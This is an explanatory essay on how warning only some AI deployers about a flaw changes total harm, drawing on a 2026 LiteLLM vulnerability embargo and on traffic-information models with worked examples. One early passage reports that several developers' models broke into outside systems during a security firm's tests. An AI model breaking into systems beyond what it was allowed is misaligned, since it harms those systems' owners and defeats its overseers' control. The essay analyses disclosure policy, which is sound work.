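# Warning only some AI deployers: when partial access to safety information raises or lowers total harm

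## Warnings, recipients and total harm

When someone discovers a flaw in an AI system, or a new way of misusing one, the organisations at risk rarely all find out at the same time. The discoverer may first tell the system's maker, paying customers or a group of trusted firms, and tell everyone else later or never. Organisations that receive the warning change what they do, which can help or hurt those that don't. The same problem arises in road traffic when only some drivers learn of an accident ahead. In some traffic models, the extra information leaves drivers as a whole worse off. Whether AI warnings have a similar effect depends on what the recipients do next and who is harmed as a result.

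An October 2026 case involving LiteLLM shows how such a warning works in practice. LiteLLM is a gateway, software that sits between a company's applications and the AI models they call. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that enterprises commonly use it to connect to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 installations open to the internet. A single flaw in the gateway can therefore expose many businesses.

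On October 6 the company behind the gateway finished a fix for a critical flaw that affected only installations with an enterprise licence. According to LiteLLM (2026), an attacker with network access to the gateway but no login could become its administrator, and in some configurations could then run any code on the machine. The company put patched versions in a private registry (a download site with restricted access), tried to notify every enterprise customer, and did not publish the fix until October 27. The time in between was an embargo, a period when chosen recipients know of a flaw and have agreed to keep it from others.

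The company kept the fix private because an attacker can now give a public patch to an AI model and ask which hole it closes. The worry had some basis. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attackers exploited an earlier flaw in the same gateway within days of its disclosure in April. LiteLLM calls the private release a success because customers had time to upgrade before attackers had what they needed. But the company struggled to make sure that every affected customer knew of the fix and had applied it, so the embargo ran a week longer than planned. On the last day it was still asking customers who had received no notification to write in. So for part of those three weeks, some exposed customers could protect themselves while others probably could not.

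### Developers, deployers and auditors

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model. A deployer uses a model in a product, a service or an internal process, as LiteLLM's enterprise customers do. One organisation can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs ChatGPT.

Auditors are outsiders who examine AI models or the organisations that build and use them. They send warnings as well as receive them. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to telling developers about serious flaws before telling the public, where this is reasonably likely to reduce harm. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular, a firm that tests models for cybersecurity risks, told four developers in late July 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests in May.

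A warning informs its recipient of a flaw, a misuse method or an incident in time to prevent harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes three kinds of content in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026): exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards); threats, such as particular attackers and their methods; and dangerous model capabilities. The brief also separates information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a past incident. Such a report becomes a warning only when its contents reach someone who can still prevent harm.

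A deployer that receives a warning can patch the flaw, if a patch exists. Otherwise it can restrict the system, for example by turning off a feature or limiting who can log in. It can switch to a fallback, such as another model, another provider or human review, or it can pause the service. It can also check its records for signs that someone has already exploited the flaw. An auditor can mostly just check its clients' records for such signs and then press the clients to act.

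These responses affect others in very different ways. A deployer that patches its own gateway does almost no harm to other deployers. If it switches to another provider, it takes up capacity that others may need in the same hour. If it shuts out an attacker, the attacker may target another deployer instead.

### Three meanings of "partial"

The phrase "partial information" covers three different situations.

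Partial coverage means only some of those at risk receive the warning. The maintainers of vLLM, a program for running AI models, choose it for some flaws. Under vLLM's *Security Policy*, they may privately tell selected organisations about a flaw, typically a few days before a release.

Partial content means that recipients learn only some of the relevant facts. The public, for example, learned of the Irregular incidents through separate announcements by four companies over seven weeks. For much of that time, as Constantin describes, the press treated the events as unrelated breakouts. Each announcement could be accurate and still leave out the most important fact, that the breaches were all part of one issue at one testing firm.

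A noisy warning is one that sometimes reports a flaw that doesn't exist, or reports no flaw when there is one.

A single warning can be partial in all of these ways, so a model has to treat them separately. Verhoef and Nijkamp (1995) did this for road users by dividing drivers into informed and uninformed groups and separately varying whether the information was perfect, imperfect or missing. Without this separation, people easily mistake a result about one kind of partial information for a result about another. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey, for instance, found in a model of the morning rush hour that telling all drivers the exact capacity of each road lowers expected travel costs, while imperfect information may not. That finding concerns noise and doesn't show what happens when half the drivers hear the exact truth and the other half hear nothing. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu,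 Makhdoumi Kakhaki and colleagues study the effect of telling certain drivers about additional routes, which mixes content with coverage. Someone deciding whether to warn a third of deployers about a real flaw most needs results on coverage.

### Externality and equilibrium

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a small business that uses the same AI model to check insurance claims. The model has a flaw that will cost each of them an expected $6,000. Their only fallback is a human review desk that both can hire. It costs $2,000 if only one of them uses it, but $5,000 each if both do, because claims pile up.

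Now suppose Ana and Ben both know about the flaw. If Ben stays with the model, Ana's harm is 2 at the desk and 6 with the model. If Ben goes to the desk, her harm is 5 at the desk and still 6 with the model. She goes to the desk either way, and by the same reasoning so does Ben. Both going to the desk is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can reduce their own harm by changing only their own choice. Their total harm is 10.

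They would have paid only 8 if just one of them had moved. Whoever moves second saves 1 but adds 3 to what the other pays. That 3 is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that one party's choice creates for others. Externalities can also be beneficial. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) notes that drivers who detour around an incident also relieve the affected road for drivers who never heard of it. This benefit lasts until so many drivers take the detour that it jams too.

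### Better information for one person and for many

Better information cannot leave a person who decides alone worse off, provided that she uses it well. The exact version of this claim goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he counted source A as more informative than source B if every level of risk that someone can attain with B is also attainable with A. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, that one could produce B's signals by adding randomness to A's. Anyone who has A can therefore turn it into B, or ignore it, so having A cannot leave her worse off.

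Suppose a clinic uses an AI model that has a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous flaw. The clinic loses 100 if it runs a flawed model, and 20 if it pauses, whether or not the flaw is real. Without a warning, it runs the model, because running loses 10 on average and pausing loses 20. A warning that is always right lets the clinic pause only when the model is flawed, which cuts its average loss to 2.

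Suppose instead that the warning always comes when the flaw is real but also comes in 20% of cases where it is not. The clinic hears a warning 28% of the time, and each warning means about a 36% chance of a real flaw. Pausing is still the better choice, and the average loss is 5.6. If false alarms come in 60% of the harmless cases, a warning means only about a 16% chance of a flaw. The clinic should then ignore it, and the average loss returns to 10. If the clinic weighs the warning correctly, its average loss never exceeds 10, however noisy the warning is.

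The theorem's guarantee holds only if people use information well. A clinic that took all those poor warnings at face value would pause 64% of the time and have a loss of 12.8, more than if it had no warnings at all. The theorem assumes that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) notes that the guarantee fails in many leading models of how people actually revise their beliefs, including models of people who update too little or favour evidence for what they already think.

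The theorem also assumes that nobody else reacts. Ana loses 2 when she alone knows of the flaw and 5 once Ben knows too, even though her own information is as good as before.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described another way for news to hurt a group, without any crowding. He imagined a community of identical people who trade claims on next year's corn but cannot change the size of the harvest. One person who secretly learns the size can profit by trading at the old prices. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and each person ends up with the same corn as before. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the news.

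The value of information can fall below zero when people's prospects differ. Suppose one farmer's field yields 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry year, another's does the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally likely. If the farmers agree in advance to share, each is sure of 50 sacks. If a reliable forecast arrives before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so before the forecast each faced an even chance of 100 sacks or none. The total harvest is the same either way, but farmers who dislike risk would both prefer, beforehand, not to hear the forecast. Hirshleifer concludes that a community of such people would pay a forecaster to keep quiet until they had traded. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a general trade-off in which public information helps people prepare for a shock on their own but weakens their ability to insure one another against it.

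This result does not carry over directly to AI warnings, because it depends on nobody being able to use the news to produce more or lose less. Hirshleifer finds that public information does have social value when people can redirect their investments, though that value must be weighed against the added risk. A deployer with a patch to install is much closer to this second situation, since it can prevent a loss outright. Hirshleifer also mostly leaves aside the cases between one informed person and a fully informed public, which include warning only some deployers. His paper does establish that Blackwell's guarantee holds only for a single decision-maker. For groups, as Wu and colleagues remark, it is generally difficult to say in advance whether information helps, hurts or does nothing, so each case has to be worked out separately.

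### None, some and all

Total harm is the sum of expected losses for everyone affected, including those who were not warned, plus the cost of precautions. Let *s*, the share informed, be the fraction of deployers (or drivers, or auditors) that receives the warning, and let H(*s*) be the resulting total harm. Whether a partial warning raises or lowers total harm depends on how H(*s*), for *s* between 0 and 1, compares with H(0), where nobody is warned, and H(1), where everyone is.

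Even with only two people, Ana and Ben, total harm can follow three different patterns as more of them are warned. In each row below, the flaw causes them a total harm of 12 if neither is warned. The figures are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| What recipients do | Neither warned | Ana warned | Both warned | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a patch that costs 1 | 12 | 7 | 2 | Steady fall |
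| Move to the shared review desk | 12 | 8 | 10 | Fall, then rise |
| Block attackers at a cost of 1, and the attackers turn to whoever is left | 12 | 13 | 2 | Rise, then fall |

In the bottom row, Ana's precaution prevents no harm overall, because the attackers take from Ben what they would have taken from both. The cost of her precaution then adds to the total harm. When both are warned, the attackers have no unprotected target left.

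The two lower rows are non-monotonic, meaning that harm rises over one range and falls over another. Some traffic models show this pattern. In *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016), expected total cost drops sharply as the first few drivers learn of an incident. As more drivers learn of it, the cost stays level and then, under some conditions, rises.

"Some is worse than none" means that H(*s*) is greater than H(0), which in the table is true only for the attackers. "Some is worse than all" means that H(*s*) is greater than H(1), which is true for the attackers and also for the ordinary patch, where warning Ana alone still cuts total harm from 12 to 7. So evidence that partial coverage does worse than full coverage is no reason to keep a warning from the few people one can reach, and if anything it is a reason to reach more of them. To justify warning nobody,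 one has to show that partial coverage does worse than no coverage. At the review desk both claims are false, because total harm is lower when one person is warned than when neither or both are.

The effect of a partial warning also depends on how many deployers receive it and which ones. Warning a tenth of deployers may lower total harm while warning half of them raises it, and when deployers differ, warning two groups of the same size can have opposite effects. The effect may change over time as well. In the laboratory experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, informing all users was counterproductive in the short run, but once people had adjusted their behaviour, informing some or all of them gave better results than informing nobody.

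## What Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey showed about informing drivers

Three economists, Richard Arnott, André de Palma and Robin Lindsey, developed much of the theory of how information affects traffic. Small recalls in *The Bottleneck Model* (2015) that Arnott visited him in the early 1980s with a ten-year plan to develop William Vickrey's 1969 model of the morning rush hour. In Vickrey's model, drivers choose when to leave home, and congestion arises because too many leave at about the same time. The model is useful for studying warnings because people who receive a warning often change when they act as well as what they do.

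Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey's 1991 paper on driver information is about noisy warnings. Later researchers studied accurate warnings that reach only some drivers and got a rather different answer.

### Vickrey's bottleneck

Suppose 4,000 people drive to work along one road, and a narrow point on it lets through 2,000 cars an hour. They all want to arrive at 9:00. *N* drivers need *N*/*s* hours to get through a point with a capacity of *s* cars an hour, so this group needs two hours. (Here *s* is the road's capacity, not the share informed.) Almost everyone must therefore arrive early or late, and many also have to queue.

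Suppose an hour in the queue costs a driver $12, an hour of arriving early costs *b* = $8, and an hour of arriving late costs *g* = $24. Peer, Koster and colleagues, in *Traffic incidents and the bottleneck model*, also assume that being early costs the least and being late costs the most. If being early cost more than queueing, the model could reach equilibrium only with a crowd of drivers leaving at the same instant.

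In equilibrium, no driver gains by leaving at a different time (*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, 2025). The drivers are all alike, so they all bear the same cost. The first and last drivers meet no queue, so the first bears only the cost of being early and the last only the cost of being late. They arrive two hours apart, so if the first is early by *x* hours, the last is late by 2 − *x* hours. Their costs are equal when 8*x* = 24(2 − *x*), which gives *x* = 1.5. The first driver therefore arrives at 7:30 and the last at 9:30, and each bears a cost of $12.

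The same steps with letters in place of numbers give a cost per person of *dN*/*s*, where *d* = *bg*/(*b* + *g*). In this example, *d* is 8 × 24 / 32 = $6 per hour and *N*/*s* is 2 hours, so the cost is again $12.

The queue makes everyone else's cost the same. A driver who arrives at exactly 9:00 has no cost for being early or late, so her time in the queue must cost her $12, which means she leaves home at 8:00 and waits an hour. For the queue to grow that long, drivers must leave at a rate of 6,000 an hour between 7:30 and 8:00, three times the road's capacity. After 8:00 the rate drops to about 667 an hour and the queue slowly clears.

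As Small explains, half of the total cost in this basic model is time spent queueing, all of which is wasted. If drivers left home at the rate the road can carry, they would arrive at the same times as before without any queue. A toll that varied over the morning could achieve this. Without one, each driver ignores the delay they cause. The total cost is *dN*²/*s*, so one more driver adds $24 to it but bears only $12, and the other $12 is an externality.

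Suppose an accident halves the road's capacity for the whole morning. The rush then lasts four hours instead of two, from 6:00 to 10:00, and the cost per person doubles to $24. That is the cost when everyone knows of the accident before leaving home and can choose a new departure time.

The model leaves out a lot. For example, it assumes that people all want to pass the same point at the same moment. Small points out that they don't, if only because they work in different places, and he thinks further progress will require dropping this assumption, especially in empirical work.

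### What an accurate warning is worth

Suppose the accident happens on one day in five. Without a warning, drivers don't know which day it will be, but as Peer and colleagues note, they can learn the odds from experience and adjust when they leave. *The value of partial and full pre-trip information under stochastic demand* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for finding the cost, and it is simple to apply here.

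The first driver leaves *x* hours before 9:00 and pays 8*x*, whatever happens that day. The last driver leaves two hours later, just as the queue clears on a normal day. On an accident day, half of the cars are still ahead of her, so she queues for two more hours and arrives two hours later, at a combined cost of $36 an hour. Her expected cost is therefore 24(2 − *x*) plus a one-in-five chance of $72. The two drivers' costs are equal when *x* is 1.95, so the first driver leaves at 7:03 and everyone's expected cost is $15.60.

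If every driver has an accurate warning, each pays $12 on four days out of five and $24 on the fifth, or $14.40 on average. This saves each driver $1.20 a day.

### The 1991 result

De Palma and colleagues' 1991 paper, which later work usually cites under Arnott's name, models drivers who choose both a route and a departure time. Two roads lead to work, and the capacity of each varies at random. Giving every driver perfect information lowered expected costs, as in the example above. Imperfect information could raise them by leading drivers to change their departure times in ways that made congestion worse.

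Small explains the result by the gap between private and social cost. A driver who hears an imperfect report moves to whichever time or route now looks best. Her move may raise other drivers' costs by more than it lowers her own expected cost. If many drivers switch to the same time or route, it can become more crowded than the one they left.

False alarms can have this effect even with a single road. Suppose a traffic service sends an alert on every accident day and on half of the normal days. Drivers then get an alert on 60% of days, and one alert in three is real. On days without an alert, they know the road is clear, and each pays $12.

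On alert days the first driver leaves *x* hours before 9:00 and again pays $8*x*. The last driver leaves at 9:00. If the alert is false, she drives straight through and pays nothing. If it is real, 4 − *x* hours of queue remain, which cost her $36 an hour. A third of alerts are real, so her expected cost is $12(4 − *x*). The two costs are equal when *x* is 2.4, so the first driver leaves at 6:36 and everyone expects to pay $19.20. Averaged over all days, the cost is $16.32, which is more than the $15.60 drivers pay with no alerts.

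The alerts help on accident days, when the average cost falls from about $32.20 to $28.60. But on false-alarm days it rises from about $11.40 to $14.50, because people set out far too early. Costs also rise a little on days without an alert, from $11.40 to $12, because drivers who are sure the road is clear all aim for the same short window instead of spreading out as unsure drivers do. Arnott, De Palma and Lindsey (1993) say in *Information And Usage Of Free-Access Congestible Facilities* that imperfect information can reduce welfare through this bunching, and they warn that driver information systems need careful design.

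With these figures, the alerts do more harm than good if they come on more than one but fewer than seven normal days in eight. At seven or more, they no longer do net harm, but they tell drivers almost nothing.

Unlike the clinic deciding whether to pause its AI model, these drivers lose as a group even though they weigh the alerts correctly and each does the best they can given what the others do. The same could happen to AI deployers whose only fallback is a human review desk that clears claims at a fixed rate, if they all need their claims cleared by the same hour. It would not happen with a patch, because one deployer's patch doesn't delay another's.

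### What the 1991 paper did not show

The 1991 paper shows that traffic can get worse when drivers have noisy information. It is commonly summarized as showing that traffic can get worse when only some drivers have information. Small, for example, writes that full information is beneficial but partial information may be harmful, which a reader could easily take to mean that harm comes from informing half of the drivers.

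Khan and Amin (2018), in *Bottleneck model with heterogeneous information*, treat the case of unequally informed drivers as an open problem that the 1991 paper raised. They set out to solve it for a single road that sometimes loses capacity. One group of drivers knows the state of the road each day, and the other knows only how likely each state is. Each group chooses departure times to minimise its expected cost, given what the other group does.

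Khan and Amin found that informed drivers are better off than uninformed ones until the share of drivers informed reaches a threshold. The gap shrinks as more drivers get the information, and above the threshold both groups are equally well off. In his 2017 MIT thesis, *Value of heterogeneous information in stochastically congestible facilities*, Khan adds that informing more drivers above the threshold doesn't change the overall pattern of departures.

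The example road shows why a threshold exists. When everyone has an accurate warning, drivers leave between 7:30 and 9:30 on normal days and between 6:00 and 10:00 on accident days. At least 333 drivers an hour leave between 7:30 and 9:30 on both kinds of day, so 667 people, a sixth of the total, could each keep the same departure time every day. Not warning them makes neither them nor anyone else worse off, so the threshold on this road is five-sixths of drivers.

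Khan and Amin's most important result for partial coverage is that total cost is always lowest when some drivers are uninformed. The best share to inform is higher when the road is less reliable. Khan puts the saving, compared with informing everyone, at up to 20% under realistic conditions. Working out the equilibrium for the example road gives the same pattern:

| Drivers with an accurate warning | Informed driver's cost | Uninformed driver's cost | Average cost |
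|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $15.60 | $15.60 |
| Half | $9.77 | $15.79 | $12.78 |
| Three-quarters | $13.30 | $15.39 | $13.82 |
| Five-sixths or more | $14.40 | $14.40 | $14.40 |

Informing half of the drivers is better than informing all of them because it spreads out departures. Uninformed drivers have to hedge against accidents, so most of them leave fairly early every day. On normal days the informed drivers wait until about 8:06, when 1,600 of the 2,000 uninformed drivers have already left. On accident days the informed drivers leave between about 6:30 and 7:10, before any of the uninformed drivers.

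Accident days do cost more this way, averaging about $27.40 against $24 when everyone knows. But on normal days, which are four times as common, the average cost falls from $12 to about $9.10.

So if the warning is accurate, informing some drivers on this road is better than informing none or all of them. Total harm falls and then rises as the share of informed drivers grows, as it does for Ana and Ben at their review desk. A reader of the common summary would expect nearly the opposite.

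The result gives limited support for warning only some AI deployers, partly because almost all of the benefit goes to the drivers who are informed. When half of the drivers are informed, the other half pay 19 cents more than they would if no one were. A rule that always picked the same recipients would leave the others slightly worse off, even though the group as a whole gained.

The other is that the uninformed drivers know how often accidents happen, and the saving depends on their using that knowledge to hedge. Deployers may be able to hedge in a similar way against familiar risks, such as outages at a model provider, but not against a new kind of attack they have never heard of, because they don't know how likely it is.

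### Later versions of the model

In the examples so far, the number of drivers is fixed. *Information and Usage of Free-Access Congestible Facilities with Stochastic Capacity and Demand* (Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, 1996) lets people decide whether to use a road or other facility whose capacity and demand vary unpredictably. Better information raised expected welfare when the elasticities were constant, meaning that a 1% rise in cost always cut use by the same percentage and a 1% rise in crowding always raised cost by the same percentage. Without constant elasticities, information could reduce welfare. Good news about a road draws in extra drivers, who delay everyone else and may gain less than the others lose.

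Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey returned to the timing of trips in their 1999 paper, *Information and time-of-usage decisions in the bottleneck model with stochastic capacity*. According to the review by Wu, Wang and colleagues, the paper found that information could reduce welfare when capacity was random, even with a constant elasticity of demand, and that imperfect information could be worse than none.

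Wu, Wang and colleagues model partial information at a single bottleneck, where the road's capacity and the number of commuters both vary from day to day and may be correlated. Every commuter gets the same accurate information, but it may cover only capacity or only demand.

Full information never raised the expected cost in this model, whether compared with no information or with information about only capacity or only demand. It made no difference in the special case where capacity and demand always fall together in the same proportion. *N*/*s* then never changes, so every day's rush has the same cost and drivers learn nothing useful from the information.

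Knowing only demand or only capacity can be worse for drivers than knowing neither. How badly congestion affects a driver depends on the ratio of demand to capacity, so a report about capacity alone works like the noisy alert. Suppose roadworks halve a road's capacity on a day when half its usual drivers stay home. The rush will last no longer than usual, but drivers who know only about the roadworks may set out much too early.

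Whether partial information raises costs depends on how closely capacity and demand are correlated. When they are unrelated, knowing only one never raises costs. When they are strongly correlated, drivers can infer one from the other, so knowing one is nearly as good as knowing both. The harm arises at moderate correlations. For reports about capacity alone, it also requires demand to vary proportionally more than capacity, and it occurs when capacity seldom drops. Reports about demand alone can do harm under a wider range of conditions.

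An AI warning can be incomplete in the same way. It might accurately report that a model provider has lost half its capacity but omit how many other customers are still trying to use it. A deployer deciding whether to switch needs both facts, because the wait depends on the ratio of demand to capacity. Wu, Wang and colleagues' result suggests that in such a case, adding the missing fact is safer than withholding the known one.

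That advice can fail when drivers have more than one route. Han, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *The value of pre-trip information on departure time and route choice*, studied two roads where capacity and free-flow travel time (how long the trip takes with no queue) can both be random. When only capacity was random, full and accurate information lowered costs, as in the 1991 paper, but when both were random, the same information could raise costs.

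One likely reason is how drivers divide themselves between the roads. If the roads differ only in capacity, a driver's loss from queueing and from arriving early or late equals the loss she imposes on others on the same road. So when drivers spread out until their own losses are equal across the roads, the losses they impose on others are equal too. This no longer holds if the roads also differ in travel time without a queue. Drivers accept a longer queue on the quicker road because the drive itself is shorter, and too many of them end up there. Telling them each morning which road is quicker can make this worse.

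Han and colleagues' result is the most serious challenge to the idea that giving everyone accurate information is at least harmless, because the information in their case is accurate and complete, and every driver has it. But whether the result holds depends on how closely conditions on the two roads are correlated, how often and how badly capacity drops, and how capacity relates to free-flow time. Han and colleagues find that full information is more likely to lower costs when the drops are severe, even if the information is not completely accurate.

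## How total cost changes with the share of drivers informed

Khan and Amin found that total cost is lowest when some drivers are uninformed, but they considered a single road, where drivers choose only when to leave. Drivers who hear of a problem can often change their route too. Models of route choice usually leave out departure times, which makes it easier to follow total cost as the share of drivers informed rises from none to all. On some pairs of routes the cost falls and then levels off, while on others it falls and then rises above its starting level.

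### Two routes and an informed minority

Suppose two routes connect two towns, and conditions on them vary from day to day. A share *L* of drivers learn the day's conditions before they set out. The others know only how often each set of conditions occurs. Everyone wants the quickest trip.

Uninformed drivers can't adjust to each day's conditions, so in equilibrium they split between the routes in a way that makes the average costs equal. Informed drivers compare the routes every morning. While they are few, they can all take the better route without crowding it enough to remove its advantage. As *L* grows, the difference in cost between the routes shrinks, reaching zero at a threshold like the one on Khan and Amin's single road.

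Uninformed drivers also adjust to the informed ones. If informed drivers crowd onto one route on every good day, that route becomes less attractive on average, and some uninformed drivers stop using it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Drivers take either a motorway or a back road. The cost of a trip is its time in hours, leaving out the driving time common to both routes. If a fraction *f* of drivers take the motorway, the cost is *kf*² there and 0.9 + *k*(1 − *f*)² on the back road. The 0.9 is the extra time the back road takes when both roads are empty. The number *k* measures how much traffic slows a road. It is 1 on clear days and 3 in fog, which covers both roads on half of all days.

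If no drivers are informed, they choose routes using the average value of *k*, which is 2. The routes take the same time on average when 2*f*² = 0.9 + 2(1 − *f*)². Because *f*² − (1 − *f*)² equals 2*f* − 1, this reduces to 2(2*f* − 1) = 0.9, so *f* is 0.725. The average trip takes 2 × 0.725², or 1.051 hours.

When every driver is informed, the routes take equally long on any given day, so *k*(2*f* − 1) = 0.9. On clear days *f* is 0.95 and a trip takes 0.95², or about 0.90 hours. In fog *f* is 0.65 and a trip takes 3 × 0.65², or about 1.27 hours. Giving every driver perfect information therefore lengthens the average trip by two minutes, to 1.085 hours.

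Now inform a share *L*. On clear days the informed drivers all take the motorway, and in fog they all take the back road. Let *u* be the fraction of all drivers who are uninformed and use the motorway. The motorway then carries *u* + *L* on clear days and *u* in fog. For the uninformed drivers, the difference in cost between the routes must average out to zero over the two kinds of day:

½[2(*u* + *L*) − 1 − 0.9] + ½[3(2*u* − 1) − 0.9] = 0

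This gives *u* = 0.725 − 0.25*L*. The motorway therefore carries 0.725 + 0.75*L* of the traffic on clear days and 0.725 − 0.25*L* in fog. When *L* reaches 0.3, these fractions are 0.95 and 0.65, the same as when everyone is informed. The threshold is 30% because that is the share of traffic that has to change routes between a clear day and a foggy one, and the remaining drivers don't need to react to the weather.

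The average cost per driver on a given day is the sum of each route's cost multiplied by the fraction of drivers on it. If *L* is the share of drivers informed, the average cost on clear days is 0.649 + 0.3375*L* + 1.6875*L*², which rises as more drivers are informed. In fog it is 1.453 − 0.7875*L* + 0.5625*L*², which falls. The average of the two differs from the no-information cost by 0.125*L*(9*L* − 1.8) for any share up to 30%. This change is negative below 20% and lowest at 10%, zero at 20%, and positive above that.

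| Share informed | Informed driver's cost | Uninformed driver's cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.051 | 1.051 |
| 10% | 0.905 | 1.055 | 1.040 |
| 20% | 0.991 | 1.066 | 1.051 |
| 30% or more | 1.085 | 1.085 | 1.085 |

Informing a quarter of the drivers gives an average of 1.065, which is worse than informing nobody and still better than informing everybody.

The cause is an externality. On these roads, each additional driver adds twice as much to other drivers' combined delay as he loses to congestion himself. When a trip takes equally long on both routes, the motorway driver loses 0.9 hours more to congestion than the back-road driver, who loses that time to the longer road instead. The motorway driver therefore delays others by 1.8 hours more than the back-road driver does. Too many people use the motorway in every case. Minimizing total cost would require 65% of drivers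 on the motorway on clear days and 55% in fog, for an average of 0.905 hours.

Without information, 72.5% of drivers take it every day. Informing drivers moves foggy-day traffic closer to the best split but clear-day traffic further from it, raising the clear-day share to as much as 95%. When only a few drivers are informed, the improvement on foggy days outweighs the harm on clear days. Once more than 10% are informed, each extra informed driver does more harm on clear days than good on foggy ones.

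Individual drivers have no reason to stop there, because each gains from learning the conditions until the informed share reaches 30%. An informed driver's cost is 0.225 − 0.75*L* lower than an uninformed driver's. If the information is free, drivers will keep taking it up until they reach the shares with the highest total cost in the table. Past about 26%, even informed drivers have higher costs than they would if nobody were informed.

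### Published examples with milder results

Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, worked out how average cost changes as the share of informed drivers rises from zero to one. Their drivers choose between a main route that sometimes has incidents and a longer one that never does, and the cost of each route rises linearly with traffic. They proved that there are two thresholds for the share informed. Above the first, informing more drivers no longer lowers the average cost and can raise it. Above the second, which is at least as high, informed and uninformed drivers have the same cost.

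In their numerical example, the main route takes 19 minutes when empty and the alternative takes 21. If incidents happen on one day in five, their formulas give an average trip of 23.94 minutes with nobody informed. This falls to 23.60 minutes when 28% of drivers are informed and stays there until 76%. It then rises to 23.64 minutes at 80% and doesn't change after that. Compared with informing no one, informing everyone saves 18 seconds a trip and informing half of the drivers saves 21.

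Even those three seconds depend mostly on Liu and colleagues' assumption that uninformed drivers know how often the others receive an incident report but don't realise that the reports coincide with incidents. If uninformed drivers did realise this, then with the same figures total cost would be lowest when 29% of drivers were informed, and informing everyone would add less than a fifth of a second. The example supports the claim that total cost can rise as more drivers are informed, but it gives little reason to worry about how large the rise is.

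Wu and colleagues assume instead that drivers understand how everyone's information relates to actual conditions. They prove that an informed group's advantage over another group never grows as drivers move into it from that group, and that uninformed drivers' costs are never lower than informed drivers' costs. When travellers can choose their own information service, the share using each service settles where everyone has the same cost, so nobody gains by switching, as with the drivers on the motorway and the back road.

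Their two-route example shows that this need not do harm. Both routes cost 20 when empty, and only one has incidents, again on one day in five. With everyone informed, two-thirds of drivers take that route on normal days and two-fifths on incident days. The threshold is the difference between these fractions, 4/15, or about 27%. Average cost falls from 20.82 with nobody informed to 20.77 at the threshold, then stays flat, and the uninformed drivers gain too.

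In this example, total cost never starts to rise as more drivers are informed, because the routes are equally quick when empty. Full information therefore leads drivers to split between the routes in the way that minimises total cost, as it does on roads that differ only in capacity.

### When information hurts

Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, analysed the two-route case more generally, comparing nobody informed with everybody informed. Information is more likely to do harm when one route is noticeably quicker than the other without traffic, and when costs are convex, meaning that each extra car adds more delay than the one before. Harm is also more likely when bad conditions tend to affect both routes on the same days and about equally badly.

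The motorway and the back road have all of these features. Removing any one of them is enough to remove the harm from informing everyone:

| Version of the example | Nobody informed | Everybody informed |
|---|---|---|
| As constructed | 1.051 | 1.085 |
| Routes equally quick when empty | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Cost rises in a straight line with traffic | 1.450 | 1.450 |
| Only the motorway's conditions vary (*k* stays at 2 on the back road) | 1.051 | 1.042 |
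| Fog strikes each route independently | 1.051 | 1.035 |

The last two rows differ from the original in what drivers can do with the news. If one road can be foggy while the other is clear, drivers can use the news to avoid the foggy one. They can't do this if fog always covers both roads. They then learn mainly whether congestion will be mild enough to make a crowded motorway worth taking, and on clear days nearly all of them decide that it is.

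*Effect of Pre-Trip Information in a Traffic Network with Stochastic Travel Conditions* (2025), which extends the model to drivers with different attitudes to risk, reports that Lindsey and colleagues found information could be harmful when costs rose with the square of traffic. They found that it always helped when costs rose linearly with traffic and capacities varied independently.

In the straight-line row, the average is 1.450 whether no drivers or all drivers are informed. Informing 15% of them lowers it to 1.433, and informing more drivers gradually raises it back. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) contains a proof of a similar tie: under its assumptions, with straight-line delays and every route in use, telling everyone leads to the same total cost as telling no one. In the paper's example, private signals, which can tell different drivers different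 things, lead to a lower total cost than either. Informing a minority is a crude version of this, since it keeps drivers from all reacting at once.

These conditions make some kinds of warning more suspect than others. An accident usually blocks one road, so drivers who hear about it can take another, whereas snow slows every road in the area. For an AI deployer, a flaw in one provider's model is like the accident, while an outage at a data centre that also serves the deployer's backup provider is more like the snow.

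### Risk and road safety

Average travel time can fall even though some drivers are worse off. De Palma, Lindsey and Picard (2008), in *Risk aversion, the value of information and traffic equilibrium*, modelled drivers who dislike unpredictable trips to different degrees. The drivers chose between a safe route, where only traffic affects travel time, and a risky one that is fast on good days and slow on bad ones.

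In the main example there are 10,000 drivers, and one day in five is bad. Without information, about two-thirds of them take the risky route, which takes 20 minutes on good days and 42.3 on bad days. The more cautious third take the safe route, which always takes 27.8 minutes. If everyone is informed, all the drivers use the risky route on good days and arrive in 20 minutes. On bad days they split between the two routes, which both take 32.7 minutes.

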